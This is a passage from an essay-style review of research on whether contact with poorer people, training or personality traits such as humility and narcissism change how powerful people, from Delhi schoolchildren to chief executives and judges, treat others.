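Some privileged people have spent years among poor people while others much like them have not, partly for reasons outside their control. Governments change school rules, and selection committees reject applicants who miss the cutoff by a point or two. Researchers can treat these differences as natural experiments. For example, a new rule may cover children who start school in 2007 but not those who started in 2006, though the two groups are otherwise much alike.

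### Poor classmates in Delhi's private schools

Most of Delhi's elite private schools stand on land that the state leases to them cheaply, on condition that they try to serve poorer families. The city ignored this condition for decades, until the Delhi High Court prompted it to act in 2007. 395 private schools then had to reserve a fifth of their places for children from households earning under 100,000 rupees a year (about $2,000), admit them free, and teach them in the same classrooms as everyone else. The order covered only new admissions, which almost always meant preschool, so older pupils still had only rich classmates.

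Rao (2018), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, compared the change to teaching American children from households on $23,000 a year alongside children from households on $200,000. He studied 2,362 fee-paying pupils in 17 schools. Eleven schools had obeyed the order at once, two a year late, and four were exempt, mostly because they stood on land owned by charities or the federal government. When he collected his data, between 2012 and 2014, pupils in grades 2 and 3 of the eleven schools had poor classmates and pupils in grades 4 and 5 did not.

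Age affects generosity, so he couldn't just compare younger pupils with older ones. Nor could he just compare the eleven schools with the exempt ones, which might differ in other ways. He combined the two comparisons:

effect = (younger − older pupils, schools under the order) − (younger − older pupils, exempt schools).

Parents who disliked the idea of poor classmates had little chance to seek out the exempt schools, which would have biased the comparison. Few elite schools were exempt, and elite schools accepted only about a tenth of applicants. The results also hardly changed when Rao looked only at children who had followed an older sibling into the same school.

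Rich pupils with poor classmates were more generous. The schools sometimes invite pupils to spend two weekend afternoons making greeting cards to sell for charity. About 24 percent of pupils without poor classmates volunteered, and having poor classmates raised that share by 13 percentage points. In dictator games with ten rupees, pupils with poor classmates gave 45 percent more to a poor child at another school. They also gave 24 percent more to a rich child at another school, so their greater generosity was not just sympathy for the poor.

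Pupils with poor classmates also seem to have come to care more about equality in general. When pupils chose how to pay two anonymous schoolmates, with nothing at stake for themselves, those with poor classmates were 12 percentage points more likely to choose four for each child over eight for one and three for the other, though the unequal split paid out more in total. Most of the Yale law students in Fisman's experiment leaned toward the larger total over equality.

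Rao also tested whether rich pupils would mix with poor children they didn't know. At a sports event, pupils watched races between poor children from a state school and rich children from a private school, and then picked a teammate for a relay. They knew they would have to spend two hours playing with that teammate afterwards. In a school without poor pupils, 35 percent of choices went to a slower rich runner over a faster poor one when the prize was 50 rupees. When the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the oldest pupils, the figure was 5 percent. Having poor classmates reduced this kind of choice by 12 points on average, about as much as raising the prize from 50 rupees to 200. (Only two private schools took part, so this result is shakier than the others.)

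In another test, pupils said how much they would have to be paid to spend a weekend morning playing at a school for poor children. They asked for 37 rupees on average, and having poor classmates lowered that amount by 7 rupees.

### An hour a day in a small group

The classroom results could have come from teachers talking more about poverty. Rao could check this because pupils spent about an hour a day doing craft projects or maths problems in groups of two to four, and ten of the 17 schools assigned pupils to these groups by alphabetical order of first name. In those schools, a rich child whose name came next to a poor child's on the register had about a 90 percent chance of having a poor partner, compared with 40 percent for other rich children.

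Children assigned a poor study partner because of their names gave a poor child a share of their money about 11 percentage points larger, and asked for 24 percent less money to attend the play date. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to volunteer, though that estimate is imprecise. In schools that didn't group pupils by name, having a name next to a poor child's on the register made no difference. Rao calculated that having a poor study partner could alone explain 70 percent of the classroom's effect on willingness to play with poor children, and 38 percent of its effect on generosity towards them.

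Parents and principals had worried that lessons would suffer. Rich pupils' English scores fell by 0.17 standard deviations, a marginally significant result, while their Hindi and maths scores didn't change. Many of the poor children spoke only Hindi at home, and teachers said that conversation in class had shifted towards Hindi. Teachers also reported more swearing by rich pupils, but no increase in disruption.

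The rich pupils in the affected grades were about eight years old and had shared a classroom with poor children for about four years. Rao measured their behaviour while they were still classmates, so nobody knows how generous they will be at forty, when some of them will be running companies.

### Two years in front of a class

Teach For America, an American charity, recruits high-achieving graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. It hopes the experience will change them enough that they press for reform once they hold power, an unusually deliberate attempt to shape a future elite.

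In 2007 Teach For America began to score applicants and set a cutoff for admission, which neither applicants nor interviewers knew. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, surveyed more than 32,000 people who had reached the final round up to 2015. Their main results come from the roughly 25,000 who had applied by 2013, a response rate of about 27 percent. Applicants just above the cutoff were about as likely to respond to the survey as those just below it.

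The cutoff was not absolute. Staff looked again at borderline cases, and some successful applicants turned the job down, so passing raised an applicant's chance of serving by only about 25 percentage points. The researchers therefore had to scale up the difference they saw:

effect of serving = difference in attitudes at the cutoff ÷ 0.25.

Mo and Conn put answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and estimated that serving had these effects, in percentage points.

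| Belief | Effect of serving |
|---|---|
| People are poor because society is unfair, not because they are lazy | +7.2 |
| A better life depends on luck and connections more than hard work | +9.3 |
| Poor students have the same educational opportunities as rich ones | −11.3 |
| Citizens' basic rights are well protected in the United States | −10.2 |
| Racial resentment | −12.6 |

The last row combines several questions about whether black Americans are worse off because of discrimination or because they don't try hard enough. The fall equals 72 percent of the gap between black and white Americans' answers in a 2008 national survey. But it was calculated by dividing by 0.25, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff must have differed by only about 3 points. The larger figure is right only if passing the cutoff changed people's views solely by getting them into a classroom. If narrowly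 missing out turned some applicants against the charity's view of the world, the estimated effect of teaching would include the effect of their disappointment.

Two further results suggest that the pupils themselves made a difference. Teachers in regions where most pupils were black came to feel 19 points closer to black Americans, while those placed elsewhere barely changed, and the pattern for Hispanic Americans was similar. This fits Hume's view that sympathy grows with nearness. New recruits who had finished the summer training but taught for less than three months showed no clear change on 24 of the 26 measures, though that group was small and modest effects could have gone undetected.

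### What the former teachers' answers can show

Most people would give a flattering answer if asked how empathetic they are, so Mo and Conn inferred perspective-taking from the former teachers' beliefs, which had moved closer to those of poorer and black Americans. But a teacher could reach the same beliefs by learning how little money her school had, or by spending two years with colleagues who already held them. Former teachers also know what their old employer would like them to think. The cutoff doesn't remove this problem, because only people who served had two years to learn the expected answers.

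Participants also took a timed test of unconscious bias by skin colour, which is harder to fake. Bias fell among those who had served, but the result was only weakly significant.

Although service changed people's beliefs, those who had served were no more likely than others to attend public meetings, contact a representative, sign a petition, campaign or run for office. An earlier study by Roland Fryer and Will Dobbie did find that former teachers from the 2007 intake were more likely to go into careers in education, so the two years may have affected their careers more than their civic participation. The change in beliefs does seem to last. Mo and Conn studied people between six months and seven years after they had stopped teaching and found no strong sign that it faded.

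### Daughters

Parents can't easily choose a child's sex, so among people with the same number of children, which of them have daughters is close to random. Several researchers have used this to study whether living with a daughter changes how powerful people treat women.

Using data from four Congresses between 1997 and 2005, Washington's *Female Socialization* (2008) found that each daughter made a member of the US House of Representatives more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Mia Costa and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2019 for the Congresses of 2007 to 2017 and found little sign of an effect. They suggested that stronger party loyalty had left less room for family life to influence members' votes.

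If they were right, the effect should have been strong in the 1980s, when the parties were less polarized. *Revisiting a Natural Experiment* (Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues, 2023) looked at 20 Congresses from 1981 onwards and found no effect in the earlier years either. Over the whole period, each extra daughter moved a member's voting score by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a plausible range that includes zero, compared with a gap of 0.649 between Democrats and Republicans. The members Washington had studied voted more liberally if they had daughters, and continued to do so in other years, but other members did not. Her sample seems to have been unusual by chance.

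Natural experiments in general call for caution. Any chance event that affects powerful people can supply one, and researchers are more likely to publish surprising results than dull ones.

The research closest to business is Cronqvist and Yu's *Shaped by Their Daughters* (2017), which covers 416 chief executives of large American companies and their 1,084 children. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1 percent higher than the median company on a standard rating of social responsibility, mainly for diversity, the environment and treatment of employees. The pattern also held for first-born daughters, whose sex is least affected by parents' decisions to have more children. But Washington's result also passed careful checks on her own data and failed only when others looked at different legislators, so this finding may not hold for other chief executives.

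*And the children shall lead* (Calder-Wang and Gompers, 2021) found that venture capital partners with more daughters were more likely to hire women as partners. That may be more believable than a broad effect on corporate conduct, because a man deciding whether to hire a woman might naturally think of his daughter. The concern would still be narrow, since thinking of his daughter gives him no similar reason to think about the people who clean the office.

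### Economics for judges

Between 1976 and 1999 almost half of all US federal judges attended an intensive economics course at an institute that the law professor Henry Manne had set up for them. The In These Times article *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* reports that the course lasted two to three weeks and that both Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas took it. The course was often full and took judges in the order they applied, so chance partly determined when each judge attended.

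Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, compared the same judges' decisions before and after the course. After attending, the judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave harsher criminal sentences. The Intercept (2018) reported that the researchers matched attendance records to 380,000 appeal cases and found that votes against labour and environmental agencies rose suddenly once a judge had attended. In an early draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) estimated that sentences were 20 percent, or ten months, longer after a 2005 Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. The last judges in the data had taken the course by 1999, so this effect lasted at least five years.

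One idea that spread through the judges' opinions was "optimal deterrence", under which a judge weighs the crimes a sentence may prevent as well as the person in the dock. A judge who thinks this way is considering victims she will never meet, as Bloom recommends, so it would be too simple to say that economics made the judges callous. Potential victims benefit only if ten extra months in prison deter anyone.

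Most judges are middle-aged or older and have years of professional habit. The course was far shorter than two years of teaching, but it gave them a method they could use in case after case. A short lecture on the value of empathy gives an official much less to apply at work.

### Wages under managers with business degrees

Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2025), in *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing*, studied what happens to workers when a chief executive with a business degree takes over from one without. Within five years, wages in American companies were 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been, and the share of the company's income that went to workers was 5 percentage points lower. In Denmark both figures were about 3. For an imaginary company with 10,000 workers earning $50,000 each, a 6 percent cut comes to

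10,000 × 50,000 × 0.06 = $30 million a year.

Profits rose, but output, investment, employment and productivity did not, so the gain to shareholders came largely out of pay. Lower-paid workers lost somewhat more than others.

A board might hire a chief executive with a business degree because it already wants to cut costs. So the researchers looked at handovers that followed a retirement or, in Denmark, a death, and found similar results. They also used the fact that American boards with more MBA holders were more likely to choose a chief executive with a business degree. This test is less convincing, since directors with MBAs may favour lower wages and wait for a new chief executive to carry them out. The researchers reply that boards rarely get involved in running companies, and that pay at the firms they compared had not been diverging before the handover.

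In a separate study of Danish exporters, managers without business degrees shared the gain with workers when foreign demand for the company's products rose for reasons outside its control. Their workers' wages rose 1.7 percent when value added per worker rose 10 percent. Wages didn't change under managers with business degrees. The two groups behaved alike when demand fell.

People who go to business school may already be less inclined to share. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu, He and le Maire (2022) studied Danes who chose a business degree under the influence of role models, and concluded that the degree itself changed how they later paid their workers. They have since moved that question to a companion paper, so it is less settled than the fall in wages.

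Danish managers with only an economics degree did not have the same effect on pay. The researchers attribute the effect of business degrees to two ideas common in business schools: that a manager's duty is to shareholders, and that good companies are lean. American companies' annual reports emphasized both ideas more after a manager with a business degree took over. If this is right, the managers may sympathize with their staff as much as before and still not raise their pay, because they believe that sharing a windfall with workers means taking it from its rightful owners. In Scholl's experiments, too, it mattered what people thought their power was for.

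### Why a site visit is not two years of teaching

The effects on generosity in Delhi were moderate, at 0.45 standard deviations for gifts to poor children and 0.30 for volunteering. They were about as large as the average gain in trials of empathy training, but Rao measured what pupils did with their money and weekends, while most of those trials relied on participants' ratings of themselves.

The age of people already in office makes it harder to know whether contact would change them. Hoffman and Slote would expect childhood to matter most, and the Delhi pupils were at an age when children are still working out what counts as fair. About a fifth of the Teach For America applicants were 25 or older. Their beliefs seem to have changed in much the same way as those of younger applicants, but there were too few of them to be sure, and Mo and Conn knew of no earlier studies of contact between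 groups among people over 25. The judges were much older and still changed how they decided, though a set of ideas changed them. Nobody has shown that contact with poor people would change a chief executive of 55 as much.

When chief executives do seek contact, they usually visit a site, and the difference in time alone is enormous. A teacher who spends six hours a day with pupils for two school years of 180 days has

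2 × 180 × 6 = 2,160 hours

of contact. A chief executive who spends four hours at a warehouse every three months has 32 hours over the same two years.

A site visit also differs from these cases in the relationship between the two sides. Mo and Conn draw on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that contact reduces prejudice best when the two sides have equal status in the situation, share a goal, cooperate, and have the support of people in authority. The Delhi study partners had to finish the same maths problems. A Teach For America teacher has more authority than her pupils, but the charity judges her by their results, so she needs them to succeed. During a site visit, everyone the chief executive meets depends on him. The site manager has probably tidied up and chosen who will speak, and the chief executive can leave whenever he likes.

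A visit can still teach a chief executive something, such as how far the staff have to walk to a toilet. It may also move him, as the sight of the ox moved King Xuan, but Mencius still had to persuade the king to do anything for his people. For something closer to teaching, the executive could work in the warehouse for several months, with the same targets as everyone else and a supervisor free to tell him he was too slow. Even then he would go home to a different life, and everyone would know he would be the boss again.

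## Studies of humility and outlook in chief executives and founders

A chief executive who took a job in her own warehouse would learn little unless she was willing to hear that she was too slow. That willingness is part of humility. Philosophers disagree about what else humility involves, and some of their definitions would exclude almost anyone who has built a successful company.

### Can a brilliant founder be humble?

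Suppose a founder called Nora runs a company whose software writes shift rotas for hospitals. She is an exceptional designer, and for ten years she has usually been right when her staff disagreed with her. One day a nurse writes that the software keeps giving her an early shift straight after a late one, and that she nearly fell asleep while driving.

The philosopher Julia Driver defines modesty as a lasting tendency to underrate oneself despite the evidence, according to *The Social Dimensions of Modesty*. By that standard, Nora is modest only if she thinks she is a worse designer than she is. She would then defer to people who design worse rotas, and she might still throw the letter away, because underrating her talent wouldn't make her notice her mistakes. Driver separates modesty from humility, though, and according to *Demystifying Humility's Paradoxes* she allows that a humble person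 can have an accurate, perhaps unflattering, picture of himself. In his reply to Driver, *Modesty without Illusion*, Jason Brennan argues that modesty doesn't require ignorance either. He thinks modest people judge themselves by a higher standard than they apply to others, so Nora could know that her rotas beat every competitor's and still be dissatisfied.

Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, define the trait as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". To own a limitation is to admit it, care about it and do something about it. Nora can be sure of her talent and still know that she has never worked a night shift, so she reads the letter and hires a former nurse. This kind of humility suits a founder well because she can have it without believing anything false or being meek. Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding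 middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, built a questionnaire on this definition and found that high scorers were more assertive, took more pride in real achievements and had less of the pride associated with arrogance.

Some critics think the definition leaves out how humble people treat others. Baehr (2022), a proponent, replies that owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people. For example, Nora would presumably have to tell the nurse that the company had made a mistake. It is harder for someone in her position to own limitations she doesn't know about, and her staff may have learned not to mention them.

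The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought that preoccupation with ourselves is the main thing that keeps us from being good. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970) she describes brooding at her window over some damage to her prestige until she notices a hovering kestrel and, for a moment, thinks of nothing else. She called humility "selfless respect for reality". On reading the letter, Nora might think first about what it could do to next month's sale to a hospital chain, whereas Murdoch's humble person would think about a tired woman on a dark road. Nora's position, rather than her talent, stands in the way of this kind of humility, because her fortune and reputation depend on the software and almost any news about it is also news about her.

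### Why humility might help where empathy doesn't

A leader's empathy depends on what she already knows or imagines. The foundation head who pictured village mothers with a free morning could have felt for them deeply and still run a programme that few of them could use. If she had been humble in Whitcomb's sense, she would have suspected that she didn't know how they spent their mornings, and sent somebody to ask them. Asking also worked better than imagining in the experiments of Eyal, Steffel and Epley. A leader can ask people for whom she feels very little, so the distance that weakens sympathy matters less.

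But humility doesn't by itself make a person care about others. A tobacco executive might admit his mistakes, thank the subordinates who point them out, and sell more cigarettes as a result. He would meet Whitcomb's definition of humility, though perhaps not Murdoch's, because he must avoid looking closely at his customers.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers can't simply ask leaders how humble they are because, as Robinson remarks in *I am so humble!*, a man who boasts about his humility probably isn't humble. Most ask subordinates instead. Bradley Owens and David Hekman interviewed 55 leaders about what humble leaders do, and Owens and other colleagues later wrote a questionnaire that staff use to rate their boss. It covers whether he sees himself accurately, appreciates other people's strengths and can learn from them. This is close to Whitcomb's account, but adds some appreciation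 of others. Amy Ou and her colleagues use a broader idea, nearer to Murdoch's, that includes accepting that one is not the centre of the universe.

Ou's team interviewed the chief executives of 63 private Chinese companies and surveyed about 1,000 of their managers, according to Arizona Daily Independent's *Humble CEOs benefit companies more than jerks* (2014). They chose China because they expected humility to vary widely there. The team reported that a humble chief executive's influence spread down through the managers. For *Do Humble CEOs Matter?* (2018), Ou and two colleagues surveyed the chief executive and finance chief at each of 105 private American hardware and software firms with fewer than 500 employees. In firms with humbler chief executives, the top managers shared more information and made more decisions together.

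These ratings record how a boss treats the people who work for him. Nora's finance chief could truthfully give her top marks for listening while the nurse's letter sat unopened. Subordinates also see only what a boss chooses to show them, and an ambitious manager can learn to ask for criticism in meetings.

### What the latest pooled analysis found

Silard, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Leader expressed humility*, pooled 99 samples that used Owens's definition. The table gives some of the correlations they found with a leader's humility, which they adjusted upwards to allow for random error in the questionnaires.

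| Outcome | Correlation with the leader's humility |
|---|---|
| Subordinates' trust in the leader | 0.61 |
| Subordinates' job satisfaction | 0.50 |
| Subordinates' job performance | 0.29 |
| Performance of the whole firm | 0.37 |
| Subordinates leaving | −0.13 |
| Subordinates' misconduct at work | −0.04 |

A leader's humility is most closely linked to how subordinates feel about the boss and the job. Its link with misconduct could be zero. The estimate for whole firms is large but rests on only five samples, whose results varied so much that Silard and colleagues put the likely range across settings at 0.04 to 0.71.

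Much of the effect may also come from a broader quality called "authentic leadership", which means being self-aware, open and guided by one's own values. Leaders rated highly for humility tend to be rated highly for authentic leadership too, with a correlation of 0.63. After Silard and colleagues allowed for authentic leadership, humility accounted for only a further 2.3 percent of the variation in how well teams and firms performed, and 6.8 percent for individual workers.

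Most of the samples came from Eastern countries. Humility's links with trust and individual job performance were stronger in individualist cultures than in collectivist ones, where people put the group first. Silard and colleagues had expected humility to matter most in collectivist cultures. The figure for team and firm performance in individualist cultures was 0.20, but it came from only three samples, and the true value could plausibly be zero.

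The analysis does not cover what makes leaders humble, so it does not show how to cultivate humility in them. Silard and colleagues checked several characteristics of leaders, including age, sex and education, and found that only years of work experience was reliably linked to humility. That correlation was 0.15, based on two samples totaling 200 people.

### Why the correlations don't show that humility works

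Success can make a boss seem humble, or actually become humble. Staff think better of a boss in a good year, and a founder can admit a fault in her software more safely when sales are at a record than when the company is running out of money. Often the same employee rates the boss and reports his own satisfaction, so a cheerful employee may give high marks for both. Well-run companies may both perform well and choose humble leaders.

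Petrenko, Aime and colleagues (2019), in *The case for humble expectations*, found another way the results can mislead. Companies with humbler chief executives did better on the stock market because financial analysts expected less of them, not because they performed better. In an invented example, two companies each earn $1.00 a share, but analysts had forecast $1.02 for the one with a boastful chief executive and $0.97 for the one with a humble chief executive. Investors are disappointed by the first company, which missed its forecast by two cents, and pleased by the second, which beat its forecast by three.

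A better test would follow companies through a change of chief executive, as Acemoglu and his colleagues did for wages, and compare ratings of the old and new leaders. It might also look beyond profits to the harm companies do, which is more relevant to the nurse than share prices are. In *CEO Humility and Corporate Social Irresponsibility*, Chung, Ou and colleagues (2024) argue that humble chief executives preside over fewer harmful incidents and are more willing to correct them, because they want to protect the people their companies affect and examine information more systematically. To study this, they developed a measure that doesn't intrude on the executives.

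### Narcissism in chief executives

In 2007, Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick tried to measure the opposite trait, narcissism, also in technology companies. Few chief executives will take a personality test, so the researchers looked for signs of narcissism in public records of 111 chief executives of American hardware and software companies. They scored how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often press releases named him, how often he said "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next best-paid executive.

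Companies whose leaders scored high changed strategy more boldly and made more and larger acquisitions. Their results swung between extremes, but on average they did no better or worse than other companies. Investors who own shares in many companies can ignore such swings, but they can hurt employees, such as someone who moves house for a job in a division that closes a year later.

The index is ingenious but rather indirect. A public relations department may choose the photograph, a board sets the pay, and a founder may appear in press releases because journalists want to hear from him. The pronoun count is the weakest part. In 2015 Angela Carey and colleagues compared narcissism scores with the use of "I" and related words in more than 4,800 people, and found almost no correlation (about 0.02).

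*CEO humility, narcissism and firm innovation* treats narcissism and humility as traits that one person can combine. A founder might be convinced that he was born to transform medicine and still take notes when a junior chemist disagrees with him. If the two traits are not simple opposites, a low narcissism score is poor evidence of humility.

### Hubris in heads of government

David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson argued in 2009 that power itself can change a leader's personality, a condition they called hubris syndrome. They said it develops in office, particularly after great success, and should fade after the leader leaves. They listed 14 signs, including a messianic way of talking, contempt for advice, and the belief that one answers to history or God rather than to colleagues. To qualify, a leader needed at least three signs,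 including one of the five that doctors don't already use to diagnose other personality disorders. After studying biographies of a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, they concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had the syndrome.

If Owen and Davidson are right, choosing humble people for high office isn't enough, because some of them won't stay humble. But they made their diagnoses knowing how each career had ended. Chamberlain is remembered for appeasement, and Blair and Bush for the Iraq war. A prime minister who ignores advice and turns out to be right usually gets credit for determination. Owen had also opposed Thatcher in Parliament and criticized Blair in print. And a biography can't easily show whether a leader changed in office or merely had less need to hide what he was like.

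### The empathic chief executive in a crisis

König, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues, in *A blessing and a curse* (2020), argue that empathy helps a chief executive in a crisis up to a point and then becomes a handicap. They define empathy broadly, to include catching other people's distress, taking their perspective and feeling concern for them. They divide crisis management into four tasks and think empathy has a benefit and a drawback in each.

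| Task | How empathy helps | How it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the crisis | She picks up signs of distress early | She raises more false alarms |
| Deciding what to do | People tell her more | She favours quick relief and those whose distress she feels most |
| Explaining it to others | She shows that she cares | She accepts blame too readily |
| Returning to normal | She repairs relationships | She has less attention left for technical repairs |

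König and colleagues think a more empathic chief executive would have been more likely to notice the warnings that preceded two corporate crises. Before Coca-Cola faced a large racial discrimination lawsuit in 1999, black and other minority workers had complained of their treatment and asked the chief executive for more diversity. BP's employees had pleaded for maintenance and safety measures long before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded.

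Their example of the drawbacks is Robert Benmosche, who ran the insurer AIG during its $173 billion government rescue. In their account, he gave $450 million in bonuses to staff in the unit responsible for huge losses, and later said they were "all scared". He felt more for his employees than for the taxpayers who were paying. Bloom worries about this bias, though Benmosche may also have wanted to keep people who understood the contracts AIG had to unwind.

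König and colleagues expect an inverted U, with moderately empathic chief executives doing best, because they think the two sides of each task multiply. Perfect information is useless to someone who can't judge it fairly, and fair judgement is useless without information. They give no numbers, but a simple formula shows the idea. Let x be a chief executive's empathy, from 0 to 1. If the information she obtains equals x and her impartiality equals 1 − x, the quality of her decisions is

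x(1 − x),

which is zero at both ends and highest when x is 0.5. But suppose empathy costs her only a little impartiality, so that it falls to 1 − 0.3x. Then the quality is

x(1 − 0.3x),

which is 0.425 when x is 0.5 and 0.7 when x is 1. More empathy is now always better. The inverted U therefore depends on how large the costs are, and König and colleagues didn't measure them. Their article is pure theory. When Jonathan Bundy, one of the four, told ASU News, in *Can you have too much empathy?* (2019), that there is such a thing as too much empathy, he was reporting a prediction.

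They also measure success mainly by what happens to the company. By that standard, an apology that exposes the company to lawsuits is a mistake if the company wasn't clearly at fault, but people who were hurt may be glad of it. The same issue arises in Keum and Bhatia's 2025 work on chief executives who care deeply about their employees' welfare. Such chief executives raise morale in stable times, but Keum and Bhatia warn boards that they may be ill suited to a period of cuts. An employee who keeps his job because the chief executive hates firing people might disagree, at least if the company survives.

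### What the richest people in technology say in public

None of these studies reached the founders of the largest technology companies. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey approached all 100 people on the Forbes list of the richest in technology and obtained one face-to-face interview, so for *A class for itself?* (2021) they analysed public writing by people on the list. The 100 were worth a combined $1.08 trillion in 2017; 94 were men, and half were Americans.

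Brockmann and colleagues collected 49,790 tweets from thirty technology billionaires with verified English-language Twitter accounts, and the same number from ordinary American users. Words connected with merit appeared in 4,633 of the billionaires' tweets and 2,267 of the ordinary users' tweets. They conclude that the tech elite sees the world in more meritocratic terms. That would matter for empathy, since someone who thinks people get what they deserve may feel less for those who have little.

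But the list of "merit" words includes "great", "value", "edge" and "plus". "Great" was one of the two words the billionaires used most, so a founder who tweeted about a great quarter would have counted as a believer in meritocracy. The list of "democracy" words includes "popular" and words beginning "conferenc", so it would catch a tweet about a trade conference. Ordinary users are also a poor comparison, because chief executives in other industries probably tweet about great teams too.

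Giving Pledge letters allow a fairer comparison because the other signatories are also very rich. Seventeen of the 100 had signed the pledge. Their letters used religious words about half as often as other signatories' letters, and focused on education, progress and impact. Both groups often promised to make the world a better place. In the mission statements of 60 foundations set up by people on the list, "education" and "research" were among the most common words. "Government" and "state" were not among the top fifty, although governments run most schools and fund much research.

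Brockmann and colleagues think most of these people are not simply hypocrites but sincerely want to improve the world, and don't see how their wealth gives them more influence than a democracy should allow. We can't tell from public letters whether they are sincere, and staff may have written some of the tweets. If they are sincere, humility becomes more important, because a founder who is certain that his product does good, like Smith's sincere man of system, can easily mistake a complaint for resistance to progress.

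### Sharing money but not control

Surveys give more direct evidence of what founders think. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports four, including the largest political survey of technology entrepreneurs up to then. The founders were more liberal than ordinary Democrats on taxing and spending to help the poor, on social issues such as abortion, and on trade and immigration, but as conservative as Republican donors on regulating business. The researchers found this combination of views in no other group they surveyed.

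Founders have an interest in avoiding regulation. Broockman told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that self-interest surely explains some of their views, but he and his colleagues argue that founders' underlying values also matter. Self-interest can't easily explain why they would accept higher taxes.

Their views fit the difference between generosity and humility. Supporting redistribution requires a founder to give up money, but accepting regulation also requires him to let outsiders overrule him about his own product. Nora might gladly pay more tax to fund hospitals and still fight a rule that limits how her software schedules nurses. She may have good reasons, since regulators make mistakes and often know less about software than she does. But they can also require her to answer the nurse's complaint when she would rather not.

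The surveys are now several years old, and some prominent founders have since moved to the right. Elon Musk, for example, spent heavily to help elect Donald Trump in 2024. But the politics of a few famous founders are weak evidence about the hundreds of less famous ones, and a new survey would be more useful than another study of founders' posts.

*What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2025) describes a study in which Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein used European Social Survey data from 2012 to 2020 to compare technology workers with other Europeans. Developers were more individualistic and open to change than the general public, and put more weight on "universalism", meaning concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. Other technology workers, such as testers and support staff, were more like managers and professionals elsewhere.

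The survey measured what developers value but not whether they objected when their employer did harm, so it doesn't show that developers who care about everyone's welfare would correct a founder who has stopped listening. Be'ery and Epstein also suggest that the distinctive values come partly from who works in technology, mostly young, well-educated and well-paid men. Few of them will have worked a late shift followed by an early one, so Nora could consult every developer in the building and still not learn what the nurse knows.

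## Five cases from technology companies

So few people run large technology companies that arguments about their empathy usually rely on a handful of famous examples. A case can show how something happens, or refute a claim that it always or never does, but it can't show how common it is. These five cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out.

### Elon Musk and "suicidal empathy"

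In February 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". He was then also leading DOGE, the Trump administration's drive to cut government spending. Wolf explains in *Elon Musk wants to save Western civilization from empathy* that Musk had been repeating the conspiracy theory that Democrats bring in illegal immigrants to win elections permanently, and complaining that California pays for some of these immigrants' health insurance.

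The longer exchange, which Cohen (2025) transcribes in *Elon Musk’s Comment on Empathy Is Much Worse Than You Thought*, is milder than the famous sentence. Musk also said "I believe in empathy", and that "empathy is good, but you need to think it through". He objected that other people were exploiting it, and wanted "empathy for civilization as a whole". Cohen thinks this makes the remark worse, because the Nazis justified eugenics by putting civilization above individuals. That is a lot to conclude from one conversation. Many decent people think a leader should sometimes put the needs of many people before those of one, as the foundation head did when she turned Daniel away. But she could say that the many were 250 children, while Musk spoke of a civilization, which can't suffer, and didn't say which people would be better off.

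Earlier that month Musk had boasted online of feeding USAID, the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper". Cavalcanti and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2025 that the agency's programmes had prevented about 91 million deaths over two decades, and projected more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. The projection will be too high if other donors fill much of the gap, but even a tenth of it would be more than 1.4 million deaths.

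Musk took his phrase from Gad Saad, who taught marketing at Concordia University in Montreal until 2026 and applies evolutionary psychology to consumers. Saad's book *Suicidal Empathy* came out in May 2026 with Musk's endorsement. In *Unempathetic man*, d'Ancona reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Bill Ackman promoted it too. Saad calls empathy a noble virtue that evolved because humans are social animals, but says it no longer works properly in the West. In his view, people there feel it too strongly and for the wrong targets because they are guilty about their privilege and want to look morally pure. He thinks the resulting policies on immigration, crime, homelessness and transgender athletes harm the societies that adopt them. One of his examples is Karsten Nordal Hauken, a Norwegian who said he felt guilty when his country deported the Somali man who had raped him.

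Admirers of the book think it explains an inconsistency. In the Washington Examiner's *Gad Saad, the doctor who diagnosed the West* (2026), Daniel Ross Goodman asks how people who felt so strongly for black victims of racism could feel so little for Jewish victims of antisemitism. Filocomo, in *Self-Flagellation Nation* (2026), objects to pity for people born in poorer countries only when it leads Westerners to hurt their own.

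According to Stivers, who reviewed the book for UnHerd, Saad's most intelligent critics tend to half-agree with him. Ben Sixsmith, in Quillette's *Playing Gad* (2026), imagines a homeowner called Jane who takes in a homeless man, James. When he abuses her, she puts up with it, reasoning that she herself would behave so badly only if something terrible had happened to her. Sixsmith thinks she wrongly assumes James is like her, and that if she understood him better she would want him in rehab rather than in her guest bedroom. He accepts Saad's point about such cases but found the book almost impossible to read. According to The Bulwark's *The Smugness of Anti-Empathy Politics*, few people would dispute that empathy can go too far, but Saad forces everything into this one explanation, including attempts to combat disinformation online, and overlooks misplaced sympathy on the right, such as that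 for the rioters who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Pope rejects Saad's advice on how to allocate resources.

Saad chose stories that fit his argument, so his evidence has the same limit as the cases in this section. Norway deported Hauken's attacker even though Hauken felt guilty about the deportation, so the story shows a victim's feelings but no effect on policy. Goodman's complaint is also about uneven empathy, which is a different problem from too much empathy.

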